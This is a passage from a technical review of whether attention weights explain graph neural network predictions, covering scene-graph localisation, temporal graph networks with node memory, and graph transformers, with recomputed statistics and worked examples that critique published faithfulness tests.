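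The table shows the change in pose error on five of the drives after removing nodes, in hundredths of the combined unit.

| Drive | Top class | Second class | Third class | Top three together | Three random classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 1.02 | 1.46 |
| 04 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 2.42 | 0.18 |
| 05 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 2.59 | 0.14 |
| 07 | 2.10 | 2.11 | 2.28 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
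| 09 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 2.22 | 1.10 |

Masking any of the top three classes has almost the same effect within each drive. Panagiotaki and colleagues expected this, because the average weights of these classes are similar. But it also means the linear relation must come mainly from differences between drives. Some drives may have fewer reliable points, so any one class has a larger share of the attention and masking it disturbs the estimate more. The relation would then appear even if attention could not identify the more important class within a scene.

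The researchers report that the order of the pose changes follows the order of the divergences on every drive except 04. They cite drive 00 as an example, saying that masking the top class had the largest effect of the three, but in their table the third class had a slightly larger effect.

Removing poles has nearly the same effect as removing sidewalks, which is odd because the two differ greatly in size and shape. In the workshop paper, the translation error on drive 04 changed by 1.112 centimetres for each of the three classes. The masking procedure, rather than the missing class, may have produced most of this change. Running the same code with an empty mask would show whether it did.

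On four of the nine drives with a result for masking the top three classes together, masking just one of them changed the pose error more than masking all three. The errors from different classes may partly cancel, so the effect of a group isn't the sum of its members' effects. The measure also ignores the direction of the change, so a class whose removal improves the estimate counts as just as important as one whose removal worsens it by the same amount.

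Adding degrees to metres also affects the comparison between drives. In the workshop paper, masking the top class changed the errors by 0.35 centimetres and 0.016 degrees on drive 00, and by 1.11 centimetres and 0.002 degrees on drive 04. The effect on the combined measure is larger for drive 00, but if the angles were in radians, it would be about three times as large for drive 04 as for drive 00.

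The comparison with random classes is better evidence for the attention weights. When Panagiotaki and colleagues removed nodes, removing the top three classes changed the pose error 1.5 to 25 times as much as removing three random classes on eight of nine drives. However, on drive 07, where the difference was largest, the random classes were bicycles, traffic signs and a category for other vehicles, which probably covered few points. On drive 00, where the random classes had the larger effect, they were vegetation, tree trunks and terrain. A fairer control would remove the same number of points each time. The other kind of masking has no usable control, because the column for random classes almost exactly repeats the column for corner points, apparently by mistake.

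The two kinds of masking otherwise gave very similar results for the attention-ranked classes because of how the graph is designed. Messages within a scan travel from an object's points to its centre and on to the origin of the scan, but not back, and matches join only points of the same class. Removing the poles therefore leaves the vectors and weights of the sidewalks unchanged, so SEM-GAT is much easier to test by deletion than the lane-change network.

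### Finding a place in an office

*Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation* (Bissessur, Panagiotaki and De Martini, 2025) studies the same question indoors and compares attention with three other explanation methods. It uses a simulated office whose scene graph has about 1,300 places and 110 objects in six classes. Edges connect neighbouring places and link each place to the objects visible from it. The network has to match a place in one version of the map to the same place in another version where some objects have moved.

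Each object node contains only the object's class. The researchers left out geometry so that the network would rely on what the objects are. The network runs two rounds of message passing and then a GATv2 attention layer with three heads. This turns each place into a list of 32 numbers, called an embedding, and places with similar embeddings count as likely matches. The first suggested match was correct for 18 per cent of the test places, and at least one of the first ten was correct for 86 per cent. A simpler method that only counted the objects of each class reached 9 and 51 per cent.

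Attention helped but was not essential. The main measure of accuracy was PR-AUC, which is high when the network ranks true matches above false ones and suits tasks where true matches are rare. The full network scored 0.72, while a network with three rounds of ordinary message passing and no attention scored 0.61. The first suggestion from the network without attention was correct 16 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the full network.

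Bissessur and colleagues then removed all the objects of each class in turn, without retraining the network, and divided the change in PR-AUC by the frequency of the class. Trash cans and couches had the largest effects by this measure, and computers and chairs, the two most common classes, generally had small ones.

To rank the classes by attention, they removed each class and measured how much the distribution of attention over the objects changed, again using the Jensen–Shannon divergence and dividing by class frequency. They did the same for integrated gradients, Shapley value sampling (which estimates Shapley values from random orders) and saliency (the size of the plain gradient).

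### Agreement with class removal

Attention gave the same order in all three runs of the experiment: couch, plant, trash can, painting, chair, computer. In run 1, class removal gave trash can, couch, painting, plant, chair, computer. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between two such orders. With $d$ for the difference between a class's two ranks and $n$ for the number of classes, it is

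$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\,(4+1+1+4+0+0)}{210} = 0.71$$

Identical orders have a correlation of 1, and random orders average zero. The table below gives the same correlation for the other published rankings. In run 2, the published order for class removal lists the couch twice, so the calculation treats the second entry as the missing computer. The last row ranks the classes from rarest to most common and uses no information from the network.

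| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.77 | 0.37 | −0.26 | 0.30 |
| Saliency | −0.03 | −0.26 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Rarest class first | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

Bissessur and colleagues write that integrated gradients and attention align most closely with class removal. The averages over the three runs support this, although integrated gradients are barely ahead of a ranking by rarity. In run 1, however, integrated gradients had a correlation of only 0.14, and Shapley value sampling had the highest.

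These correlations are uncertain because there are only six classes. A random order of six classes would reach a correlation of 0.71 or more about 7 per cent of the time (49 of 720 possible orders). All the results also come from one synthetic office, so the three runs are not independent tests in different environments.

Dividing by class frequency raises a more serious problem. Suppose that removing any class lowered PR-AUC by the same amount and changed the attention by the same amount. Dividing both changes by the number of objects in the class would then put the eight paintings first and the 35 computers last in both rankings. The rankings would agree perfectly, even though neither measure distinguished between the classes. The study's attention ranking is close to this pattern, running from the rarest class to the most common except that the painting is fourth instead of first.

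This also weakens the finding that the network gives less importance to common objects. Bissessur and colleagues compare this to how search engines discount common words, but dividing by frequency alone would produce much of the pattern. Removing eight objects from every class would be a fairer comparison, because the smallest class has eight.

The attention ranking was stable across runs, which is useful for an engineer who wants a consistent explanation but isn't evidence of faithfulness. The class-removal results changed between runs, with paintings falling from third place to fifth. An attention ranking that followed these changes would have been more faithful.

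### Keeping or removing the top objects

Bissessur and colleagues got a different result with fidelity+ and fidelity−, which they computed by selecting nodes rather than whole classes. They removed the highest-scoring nodes from a place's graph (fidelity+), or kept only those nodes (fidelity−), and measured the change in the graph's similarity to that of the matching place. They combined the two measures into one score, which is high when the selected nodes are both necessary and sufficient.

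These published results are from run 1. Integrated gradients consistently had the highest combined score, even though their class ranking hardly agreed with the class removal results in the same run. Attention came second for small selections of nodes and did worse for larger ones. This suggests that attention identified a few important objects well but ranked the others less reliably. If the softmax puts most of the weight on a few objects, the rest have similarly small weights, so small differences determine their order.

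The comparison does not include a random selection of nodes, so it shows which method did better but not how good any of them was. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) includes this control for a graph attention network that analyses the composition of pictures. Removing the image regions with the highest attention reduced the model's confidence about five times as much as removing random regions. Removing regions in order from lowest to highest attention had little effect until most were gone.

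### Winning one test and losing the other

The tests can disagree partly because they measure different outputs. Fidelity here depends on the similarity between two matching places, while PR-AUC depends on whether matching places are more similar than non-matching ones. In the following invented example, a place's graph contains several computers and one trash can.

| Removed | Similarity to the right place | Similarity to a wrong place | Fidelity+ | Right place still first? |
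|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.50 | – | Yes |
| Computers | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Trash can | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.05 | No |

The computers raise the similarity to both places equally, so removing them has a large effect on fidelity+ but doesn't change the ranking of the places. The trash can distinguishes the two places. An explanation that ranks the computers first would therefore score higher on fidelity+ but lower on accuracy than one that ranks the trash can first.

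The tests also evaluate different rankings from the same method. The fidelity test uses the scores of individual objects, while the class ranking uses the change in those scores after a class is removed. Integrated gradients could therefore correctly identify which objects matter in a given place even if the change in their scores is a poor guide to how much a class matters.

Redundant objects add to the disagreement, because removing one of two interchangeable plants may change little, while removing every plant prevents the match. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) describes a similar case in images of flags, where neighbouring pixels of the same colour can easily replace one another.

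Even tests that use the same scores and the same output can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that a test that removes the selected inputs and a test that keeps only those inputs can rank two explanations in opposite orders. In experiments on images, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) compared four methods based on integrated gradients. One was the best when the least important pixels were removed first and the worst when the most important pixels were removed first.

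How an input is removed can also favour one explanation method. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* distinguishes between deleting an edge, after which the network recomputes the other attention weights, and silencing its message while leaving those weights unchanged. It introduces a version of integrated gradients for each kind of removal and tests both versions on each kind. In nine of 11 combinations of dataset and network, each version did better on the kind of removal it was built for. In a third type of network, whose edges have no weights that need recomputing, the two kinds of removal gave the same results, as the theory predicted.

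Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation should justify the choice of test. If an office manager plans to replace all the chairs, the relevant test is to remove the chair class and measure PR-AUC, without dividing by frequency. If an engineer wants to know why the robot confused two particular rooms, it would be more useful to remove individual objects and measure the difference between the right room's similarity and the wrong room's.

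## Networks of timed events

Some records, such as email archives that list who wrote to whom and when, are lists of events rather than snapshots of a scene. Temporal graph networks take such a list as input and usually predict the next link, such as whether two employees will email each other tomorrow. Explaining the prediction then requires identifying the past events that led to it. Several of these networks use attention to weight past events, but a past event can also affect the prediction in ways that the weights don't capture.

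### Attention over a node's past events

TGAT, the temporal graph attention network, dates from 2020. It works much like the graph attention network, with past events in place of edges. To compute a node's vector at time $t$, it describes each of the node's earlier events by the vector of the other node involved ($h_k$), the features of the event ($x_k$) and the event's age. Leaving aside the multiple heads, the weight of event $k$ is

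$$\alpha_k = \text{softmax}_k\Big(q^{T} W\,[\,h_k \,\|\, x_k \,\|\, \phi(t - t_k)\,]\Big)$$

where $q$ comes from the node itself and $W$ is a learned matrix. The function $\phi$ turns the age into a vector. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ST-TGExplainer*, write it as

$$\phi(\Delta t) = [\cos(w_1 \Delta t), \ldots, \cos(w_d \Delta t)]$$

with learned frequencies $w$. Suppose one of these frequencies repeats every seven days. Its cosine is then 1 for events that are exactly one or two weeks old and −1 for an event three and a half days old, so the network can learn to favour events from the same day of the week. The age also changes as time passes, so an event can be bright on today's heatmap and pale on tomorrow's, although nothing has happened in between.

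As in message passing, each additional layer reaches events one step further away, starting with the earlier events of the node's partners. Chen and Ying (2023) note in *TempME* that TGAT typically needs two or three layers to perform best. Events outside this neighbourhood don't affect a TGAT prediction, so the attention weights at least cover all the events that do.

### A memory for every node

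This is no longer true of the temporal graph network (TGN), also from 2020, which keeps a memory vector for every node. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks via Memory Backtracking*, describe the computation in two stages. When nodes $u$ and $v$ take part in an event with features $x_k$, the network computes a message and uses it to update the memory $s_u$:

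$$m_u = f_{\text{message}}(s_v, s_u, x_k, \Delta t), \qquad s_u' = f_{\text{update}}(m_u, s_u)$$

The update function is usually a recurrent unit such as an LSTM. To make a prediction, the network then combines the node's memory with its most recent events and the memories of its partners in those events. This second stage often uses attention, and a heatmap would show the attention weights.

A small infection example shows what the heatmap leaves out. Ann is infected and has a memory of 1, while Ben, Cara and Dan start at 0. At each meeting, both people add half of the other's old memory to their own. Ann meets Ben on Monday, raising his memory to 0.5. Ben meets Cara on Wednesday, raising hers to 0.25. Cara meets Dan on Thursday, raising his to 0.125.

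On Friday, the network predicts whether Cara is infected. It has one attention layer, which covers only Cara's own meetings, and it gives 0.2 to the meeting with Ben and 0.8 to the meeting with Dan. Each weight multiplies the partner's memory, and the network adds Cara's own memory:

$$0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.125 = 0.45$$

We can delete one meeting at a time and either recompute all the memories or leave them as they are. As before, the remaining weights rescale to sum to one.

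| Meeting | Attention weight | Score without it, memories recomputed | Score without it, memories unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben, Monday | none | 0 | 0.45 |
| Ben and Cara, Wednesday | 0.2 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Cara and Dan, Thursday | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Monday's meeting does not appear on the heatmap, but without it only Ann would have anything in memory and Cara's score would be zero. Wednesday's meeting appears but looks minor, because its weight of 0.2 leaves out what the meeting added to Cara's memory. The meeting with Dan is the brightest on the heatmap, but it lowers the score.

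The last column shows that a deletion test can miss the same thing. If the memories stay fixed, deleting Monday's meeting changes nothing. Liu and colleagues point out that the existing explanation methods for these networks keep the memories fixed.

A second attention layer would reach Monday's meeting through Ben, but a longer chain of infections would still extend beyond two layers. The LSTM in the lane-change system also carried old information forward, but every frame in that system had its own weight, unlike the decisive event here.

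The way the software groups events can determine whether the memory route exists. A TGN processes events in batches, and every message in a batch uses the memories from before that batch. If Monday's and Wednesday's meetings fell into the same batch, Ben's memory would still count as 0 when he met Cara, and the infection would not reach her memory.

### Attention as a baseline

Chen and Ying tested attention weights on TGAT and TGN. They averaged the weights over heads and layers, ranked the past events, kept only the top ones, and checked whether the model's yes-or-no prediction about the next link stayed the same. Their score, ACC-AUC, summarises how often it stayed the same when they kept between 0 and 30 per cent of the events, so it tests sufficiency. Their own explainer, TempME, selects small recurring patterns of events.

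| Dataset | TGAT, random | TGAT, attention | TGAT, TempME | TGN, random | TGN, attention | TGN, TempME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edits | 70.9 | 77.3 | 85.8 | 91.9 | 93.3 | 95.8 |
| Reddit posts | 82.0 | 86.8 | 96.7 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 98.7 |
| UCI student messages | 54.5 | 27.3 | 76.5 | 87.2 | 83.2 | 96.3 |
| Enron emails | 48.9 | 68.3 | 81.9 | 82.7 | 83.6 | 92.6 |
| US legislature | 54.2 | 62.2 | 96.1 | 72.3 | 75.6 | 94.4 |
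| Canadian parliament | 51.7 | 79.9 | 84.5 | 76.4 | 79.4 | 90.6 |

For TGAT, attention clearly beat random selection on five of the six datasets. For TGN, the two differed by less than two standard deviations of the random scores on every dataset. Attention therefore gave some information about which events TGAT's predictions depended on, but very little for TGN.

TGN's memory may explain part of this contrast. If a TGN keeps its memories while the test removes events from the attention stage, it can often give the same answer whichever events remain. Random selection scored much higher on TGN than on TGAT, with averages of 84 and 60. But it also scored 76 on GraphMixer, a third model that has neither memory nor attention, so memory is probably not the only reason.

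Chen and Ying's method of averaging the weights could have made attention look worse on TGAT, since Shin and colleagues found that averaging over layers gives much worse maps than following the routes through them. Averaging is less likely to have had this effect on TGN, which performs well with a single layer.

The UCI result for TGAT is the strangest. The model gives one of two answers, so a score of 27 means it usually changed its answer when given only the most attended events. Chen and Ying observe that attention and gradients work well on datasets with detailed event features, such as Wikipedia and Reddit, and can fail on those without. This fits the UCI messages, which have no features, but attention beat random selection by 19 points on the Enron emails, which have none either.

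Chen and Ying also measured how close together the selected events were in time and in the graph, because they consider connected explanations easier to understand. On the UCI messages dataset, attention scored 0.071 on this measure and T-GNNExplainer, a rival explainer, scored 0.054. The attention maps were therefore more coherent than the rival's explanations, although they were less faithful than a random choice on the same dataset.

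Xia, Lai and colleagues (2023) introduced T-GNNExplainer, the first explainer built for these models, in *Explaining Temporal Graph Models Through an Explorer-Navigator Framework*. It searches through combinations of past events, and a separately trained "navigator" speeds up the search. They report improvements of up to about 50 per cent in the area under the curve of fidelity against explanation size, and a replication, *[Re] Explaining Temporal Graph Models Through an Explorer-Navigator Framework*, reproduced their main findings. In Chen and Ying's comparison, T-GNNExplainer beat attention in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, although by less than one point in two of them.

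This comparison somewhat favours the purpose-built explainers. Chen and Ying trained TempME to select events that preserve the model's answer, which is also what the test measures, while nobody trained the attention weights to do this. T-GNNExplainer may also benefit from attention. Sussek and Heindorf (2026), in *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, note that attention weights guide its original search, which limits that version to models that have them. Attention is faster than both explainers. On Wikipedia, T-GNNExplainer took about 27 seconds per explanation and TempME 0.13 seconds, while attention weights are available as soon as the model has run.

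### Following events through the memory

Two studies from 2026 trace predictions back through the memory using layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides it among each layer's inputs in proportion to their contributions. In a toy example by Liu and colleagues, one component of a node's memory is 0.1 before an event and 0.086 after it. About 53 per cent of the new value comes directly from the old memory, so the method assigns that share of the credit to earlier events. The other 47 per cent comes from the update, and the method divides it again, mainly among the event, its timing and the two nodes' previous memories.

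Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of tracing on a simulated epidemic, a larger version of the example with Ann and Ben. Five of the 500 people start out infected, and 20 meetings take place at each time step. An infected person passes on the disease with a probability of 0.1 if both people wear masks and 0.9 otherwise. The network predicted who was infected with 81.6 per cent accuracy, close to the maximum of 84 per cent possible given the role of chance. Xiong and colleagues could work out the likely chains of infection from the simulation, so they scored each explanation from 0 to 1 by whether its top events formed a complete chain from an initially infected person to the target.

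Tracing every route, including the memory, scored 0.844, compared with 0.104 for counting only what the events contributed in the final attention stage and 0.055 for T-GNNExplainer. Xiong and colleagues did not test the attention weights, but the network's design limits how well the weights could have scored. The network has a single attention layer, so only the target's own meetings receive weights. A heatmap of those weights could show a complete chain only if the target had met one of the five initially infected people directly.

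Deleting each meeting in turn scored 0.352, better than T-GNNExplainer but far below the full tracing. A likely reason is redundancy, since a person may have several possible routes to infection. Recomputing the memories is not enough either, as a version of T-GNNExplainer that accounted for changes in memory scored only 0.021.

Xiong and colleagues also explained predictions from 468,558 political events recorded in 2018. One prediction was that the United Nations would make an appeal to the Polish legislature on 22 March. The ten events that T-GNNExplainer selected were all one or two days old. The ten that the full tracing selected were between 11 and 80 days old and included Polish citizens demonstrating against their legislature. These older events make more sense as an explanation, but four of them date from 1 January, the first day of the data, when the memories were still at their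 starting values. The selection may therefore partly reflect those starting values. When Xiong and colleagues deleted the top events for 50 such predictions, their method did better than a simple gradient method (0.098 against 0.003), but when they kept only the top events, it did slightly worse (0.173 against 0.198).

MemExplainer, by Liu and colleagues, first divides the prediction between recent events and node memories, then traces each memory back through up to five updates. They measured the KL divergence between the model's output on all events and its output on the selected ones, so lower values are better. They also ran MemExplainer with one of the two routes switched off. The table gives the results when each method could select 2 per cent of the events.

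| Dataset | Both routes | Recent events only | Memory only | TempME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 0.073 | 0.177 | 0.120 | 0.138 |
| Reddit posts | 0.164 | 0.359 | 0.583 | 0.341 |
| Wikipedia edits | 0.059 | 0.079 | 0.088 | 0.103 |
| Trade between countries | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.171 | 0.165 |

The memory matters more on some datasets than on others. Ignoring it more than doubled the error on the Enron emails but made almost no difference for trade, perhaps because countries trade with the same partners every year. On Reddit, predictions from the memory alone were much worse than predictions from recent events alone. An attention map of recent events may therefore leave out a great deal on one dataset and little on another, and a reader cannot tell which from the map alone.

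These figures come from networks that add up recent events without attention. MemExplainer also outperformed four other explainers on networks with attention, but Liu and colleagues did not compare it with the attention weights. Tracing back through more updates did not always improve the explanations, and it made them worse on the Enron emails and the UCI messages.

Two of the datasets, HMDB51 and Penn Action, contain videos of people and are closer to scene graphs. Each frame becomes a skeleton graph, with joints as nodes and the links between them as edges, and the network classifies the action. For running, MemExplainer highlighted the chain from hip to knee to ankle, and for pull-ups it highlighted the arms and legs. It selected a few links in each of many frames, while three of the other methods usually selected most of the skeleton in a single frame.

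Liu and colleagues report better fidelity than competing methods on all datasets, but the highlighted limbs are evidence only that the explanations are plausible. They used only four actions from HMDB51: climbing, sit-ups, running and pull-ups. A network might separate sit-ups from the others just by detecting that the body is close to horizontal, and a faithful map of that network would not need to highlight the moving limbs.

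### Scores for individual events

Sussek and Heindorf instead compute a Shapley value for every past event. To keep the graph intact, they replace each omitted event with an average one that has typical features and age. We can do the same kind of analysis on the infection example by removing meetings and recomputing the memories. Monday's and Wednesday's meetings then get 0.275 each and Thursday's gets −0.10, which adds up to Cara's score of 0.45. Unlike the attention weights, these values show that the first two meetings were equally necessary and that the third lowered the infection score.

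However, their method would not have found Monday's meeting in that network, because it scores only events within reach of the model's layers. TGAT uses only those events, but a TGN is also affected by older events through its memory.

A second version of the method splits each event's value between its features, its timing and its role in passing on information from more distant nodes. This revealed that a commonly used implementation of TGAT extracted event timestamps incorrectly. Attention weights could not have located this fault, because each weight covers the whole event. The heatmap would have looked normal to a user even though the network received the wrong times.

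Sussek and Heindorf report results comparable to or better than those of T-GNNExplainer and TempME on data from Wikipedia, Reddit and online courses. Their planned comparison of explainers did not include attention.

*ST-TGExplainer* is a new model that selects past events itself, so its results concern that selection and not the attention weights of a TGAT. The paper also reports that seven popular existing models predicted repeated interactions well but struggled with pairs of nodes that had never interacted. For such a pair, a heatmap has no earlier event between the two nodes to highlight, so the evidence has to come through other nodes.

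### Does the chosen time step matter more than a random one?

*Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution* (Nekka, Seba and colleagues, 2026) examines this question in AddGraph, a recurrent network that flags suspicious links. AddGraph divides the events into snapshots and keeps a hidden state for every node. Past events can affect its output in three ways. Graph attention combines the previous hidden states of connected nodes, a second attention mechanism weights each node's last two hidden states, and a recurrent unit merges the results into a new state. As a result, even the nodes in the map of current links have vectors that contain their history.

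Nekka and colleagues explain each route separately. For the last two states, they use the attention weights, which they call "exactly faithful to the model's own internal weighting". That is true by definition, but it doesn't show how much the output depends on the weights. For older snapshots, they compute the gradient of the suspicion score with respect to each earlier hidden state and select the snapshot with the largest gradient.

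They tested the older snapshots on the UCI messages, with fake links added as anomalies. For each link, they measured how much the score depended on the selected snapshot and on a randomly chosen one. The average effect was 0.127 for the selected snapshot and 0.074 for the random one. For the fake links the network flagged most confidently, the effects were 0.332 and 0.125.

The fake links flagged with confidence account for almost the whole difference. The other three groups, also of ten links each, were fake links flagged less confidently, normal links flagged by mistake and a random sample. If the overall figures weight the four groups equally, these three average 0.059 for the selected snapshot and 0.057 for the random one. The method thus seems to find an important moment when the alarm is confident and correct, but to do hardly better than chance for the false alarms that an analyst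 would most need to understand.

A random snapshot is also a weak control if recent snapshots tend to matter more than old ones. In two of the three examples that Nekka and colleagues describe, the method selected the most recent snapshot available. Comparing the method with a rule that always selects the most recent snapshot would show whether the gradients add anything.

The test does not evaluate the attention weights, because the snapshots were selected using gradients. Nekka and colleagues designed a similar test for the attention weights, replacing the most attended state with the average of the others, but they report no result. It could not have shown much, because there were only two states and their weights were nearly equal. Nekka and colleagues plan to study longer windows. The same test would be more informative on the lane-change system, which weights 36 time steps, especially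 with both a random frame and the last frame as controls.

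## Equally accurate models with different attention maps

The tests so far mostly changed the input or the weights of one trained model. We can also train a second model that predicts equally well and compare their attention maps. El and colleagues did this with four kinds of model and concluded that models with similar accuracy can use "distinct algorithmic strategies". But attention maps can also differ for other reasons.

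### Four models on seven graphs

The four models share a basic design. In each layer, node $i$ adds a weighted sum of node vectors to its own vector:

$$h_i' = \text{FFN}\Big(h_i + \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j\Big), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(q_i^{T} k_j + b_{ij}\right)$$

FFN is a small network that processes each node separately, and $v$, $q$ and $k$ are learned transformations of the node vectors. The models differ in which nodes the sum covers and where the weights come from.

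| Model | Can attend to | Weights | Closest known design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Neighbours | Set by the nodes' numbers of neighbours, not learned | Graph convolutional network |
| Local | Neighbours | Learned, $b_{ij} = 0$ | Graph attention network |
| Biased | All nodes | Learned, $b_{ij}$ = 1 / distance in the graph | Graphormer |
| Free | All nodes | Learned, $b_{ij} = 0$ | Transformer |

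El and colleagues trained versions with one or two layers and one or two heads. For each model, they averaged the attention maps across heads and multiplied them across layers to get a single map.

The task was to predict the class of every node in seven graphs. Two are the citation networks Cora and Citeseer, and three are made up of university web pages from Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin. The other two, Chameleon and Squirrel, are made up of linked Wikipedia articles, which the models had to classify by monthly traffic. Linked papers in the citation networks usually have the same topic, while most links in the other five graphs join nodes of different classes.

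El and colleagues kept only a map's strongest weights, choosing a threshold that left roughly as many entries as there are real links. They then computed the F1 score between the remaining entries and the real links. The table shows the results for two layers and two heads. The chance column gives the score of a map with the right number of links placed at random.

| Dataset | Accuracy, biased | Accuracy, free | Overlap with links, biased | Overlap, free | Overlap, chance |
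|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.86 | 0.69 | 37.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Citeseer | 0.74 | 0.69 | 39.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chameleon | 0.63 | 0.50 | 34.0% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Squirrel | 0.44 | 0.36 | 50.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Cornell | 0.62 | 0.70 | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Texas | 0.75 | 0.77 | 47.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Wisconsin | 0.78 | 0.81 | 41.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

### Maps that do not follow the links

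The free model's attention hardly overlaps with the links. The highest overlap in any version was 3.7 per cent, on Texas, or about 12 of 325 links. El and colleagues take this as evidence about the structure a model learns when it can attend anywhere. However, the free model's formula contains no information about the links. Its attention could follow them only if linked pages happened to use similar words, so the low overlap doesn't show that the model learned to disregard the links because they were unhelpful.

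The biased model's overlap of 28 to 86 per cent across all versions has the opposite problem, because some of it is built in. The model's formula adds 1 to the score of every neighbour and only 0.5 to the score of a node two steps away, which multiplies the neighbour's relative weight by 1.65. Some overlap was also built in when researchers supplied the layout of the water plant.

The bias alone can't explain why nodes outside the neighbourhood received so little attention, though. On average, such a node received at most 3 per cent as much attention as one inside, and the bias alone would leave that figure at 37 per cent or more. Much of the difference is probably due to nodes in the biased model attending mainly to themselves, which El and colleagues count as attention within the neighbourhood. It is unclear how much of this attention the model learned, rather than the bias produced, because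 the formula doesn't define the bias for a node's distance of zero from itself.

### Nodes that draw attention from everywhere

In the free model, a few nodes received high attention from all the others. They appear as vertical stripes when the map is a square table with one column per node receiving attention. El and colleagues call them "reference nodes" and suggest that the model classifies a page by comparing it with these examples. The stripes were clearer in two-layer models.

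Multiplying the layers can itself make stripes clearer. Each row of the combined map is a weighted average of the first layer's rows, so the rows become more alike. Suppose three nodes have these weights in the first layer:

| Attention from | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the second layer weights all three nodes equally, every row of the combined map becomes 0.4, 0.3, 0.3. Keeping the three strongest entries then produces a stripe at A, although B's weight on A was only 0.1 in the first layer. The stripe correctly reflects the combined weights, but it comes from the second layer mixing the nodes evenly, not from each node separately giving A a high weight. This mixing can't fully explain the stripes, because single-layer models had them too.

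### Two readings of the difference

The biased and free models are similarly accurate only on the three sets of university pages. Their accuracies there differ by at most eight percentage points, which is four or five pages in a Cornell or Texas test set of about 55. On the Wikipedia graphs, the biased model leads by 13 and 8 points. El and colleagues' conclusion about equally accurate models therefore depends on three small datasets.

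On those datasets, the maps clearly differ. The biased model attends mostly to the node itself, while the free model attends to a few distant nodes. The two models may compute their answers differently, in which case faithful maps should differ. Alternatively, different attention weights may give the same accuracy, so training doesn't favor one pattern over another and we can learn little about the task from the map.

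The second reading is plausible here because each node's own vector bypasses the attention. Suppose the words on a page give "student page" a score of 3, and each message from another page changes that score by at most 1. Because the attention weights add up to one, the final score lies between 2 and 4 for any set of weights. Both models could then classify the page correctly with almost any map. El and colleagues did not report results for a model without attention, which would show how well the words alone predict the classes.

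We would need to intervene in the trained models to separate the two readings. In each model, we could block attention to the nodes its own map highlights, then to the nodes the other model's map highlights, and then to random nodes. If the models compute differently in the way the maps suggest, each should lose the most accuracy when we block the nodes its own map highlights. If the weights are undetermined, accuracy should depend little on which nodes we block.

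We should also compare several free models that differ only in their random starting values. If their maps differ from one another as much as they differ from the biased model's map, the type of model is not the cause of the difference. This comparison is not enough by itself, because models that differ only in their starting values can learn different computations.

El and colleagues ran each model ten times and averaged the accuracies. They do not report a comparison of maps between runs or a deletion test, so their description of the reference nodes is a hypothesis.

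Both readings can also be partly right. In Kang and colleagues' brain graphs, the highlighted edges passed a deletion test but changed from one training run to the next.

### Removing the brightest node

Bismuth (2026), in *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, ran the missing kind of intervention on other models, which predicted a property of small molecules from the ZINC dataset, with about 23 atoms per molecule. Bismuth removed all attention to the most attended atom in every layer, did the same with a random atom, and divided the prediction error in the first case by the error in the second. A ratio of 1 means that the most attended atom mattered no more than a random one.

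The sink rate in the table measures how strongly attention concentrates. It is the largest share of heads that each give more than 30 per cent of their attention to the same atom. The two models in each pair of rows have almost the same error.

| Model | Error | Sink rate | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 0.064 | 0.09 | 2.06 |
| GraphGPS with an extra node | 0.066 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| GRIT without the molecule's structure | 0.542 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
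| The same, with dot-product attention | 0.543 | 0.53 | 1.15 |

In the first pair, GraphGPS's map would show one atom much brighter than the rest, but removing attention to that atom did no more damage than removing attention to a random one. GRIT's attention was more even, and its most attended atom mattered about twice as much as a random atom. Equally accurate models can therefore differ in both their maps and how informative those maps are.

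The second pair fits the idea of undetermined weights better. Attention is 2.5 times as concentrated in one model as in the other, but in both models the brightest atom matters only slightly more than a random one.

The result for GRIT is less certain than the one for GraphGPS. It comes from three training runs, with a margin of error of 0.79. When Bismuth redistributed the removed attention over the other atoms, the ratio fell to 1.35, with a margin of 0.62, so some of the original damage may have come from the missing attention weight rather than the missing atom.

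Bismuth attributes the concentration of attention to how the attention score is computed. GraphGPS uses the dot product of two vectors, so a node can attract attention just because its vector is long, whereas GRIT's score levels off as the vector gets longer. Doubling the length of one atom's vector made that atom a sink in up to 38.8 per cent of heads in a version of GRIT with dot products, but in no more than 0.2 per cent of heads in the original.

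El and colleagues' free model also uses dot products, so its reference nodes may be sinks of this kind. To support their hypothesis, they cite the benefits of adding an extra node connected to all others. But when the extra node in GraphGPS did receive the most attention, the vector its weights multiplied was only about a tenth of the average length, so even a large weight contributed little. The same test on the reference nodes could still give a different result, because molecules are much smaller than the web and citation graphs, and Bismuth's models had ten layers.

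### Averaging heads and comparing retrained models

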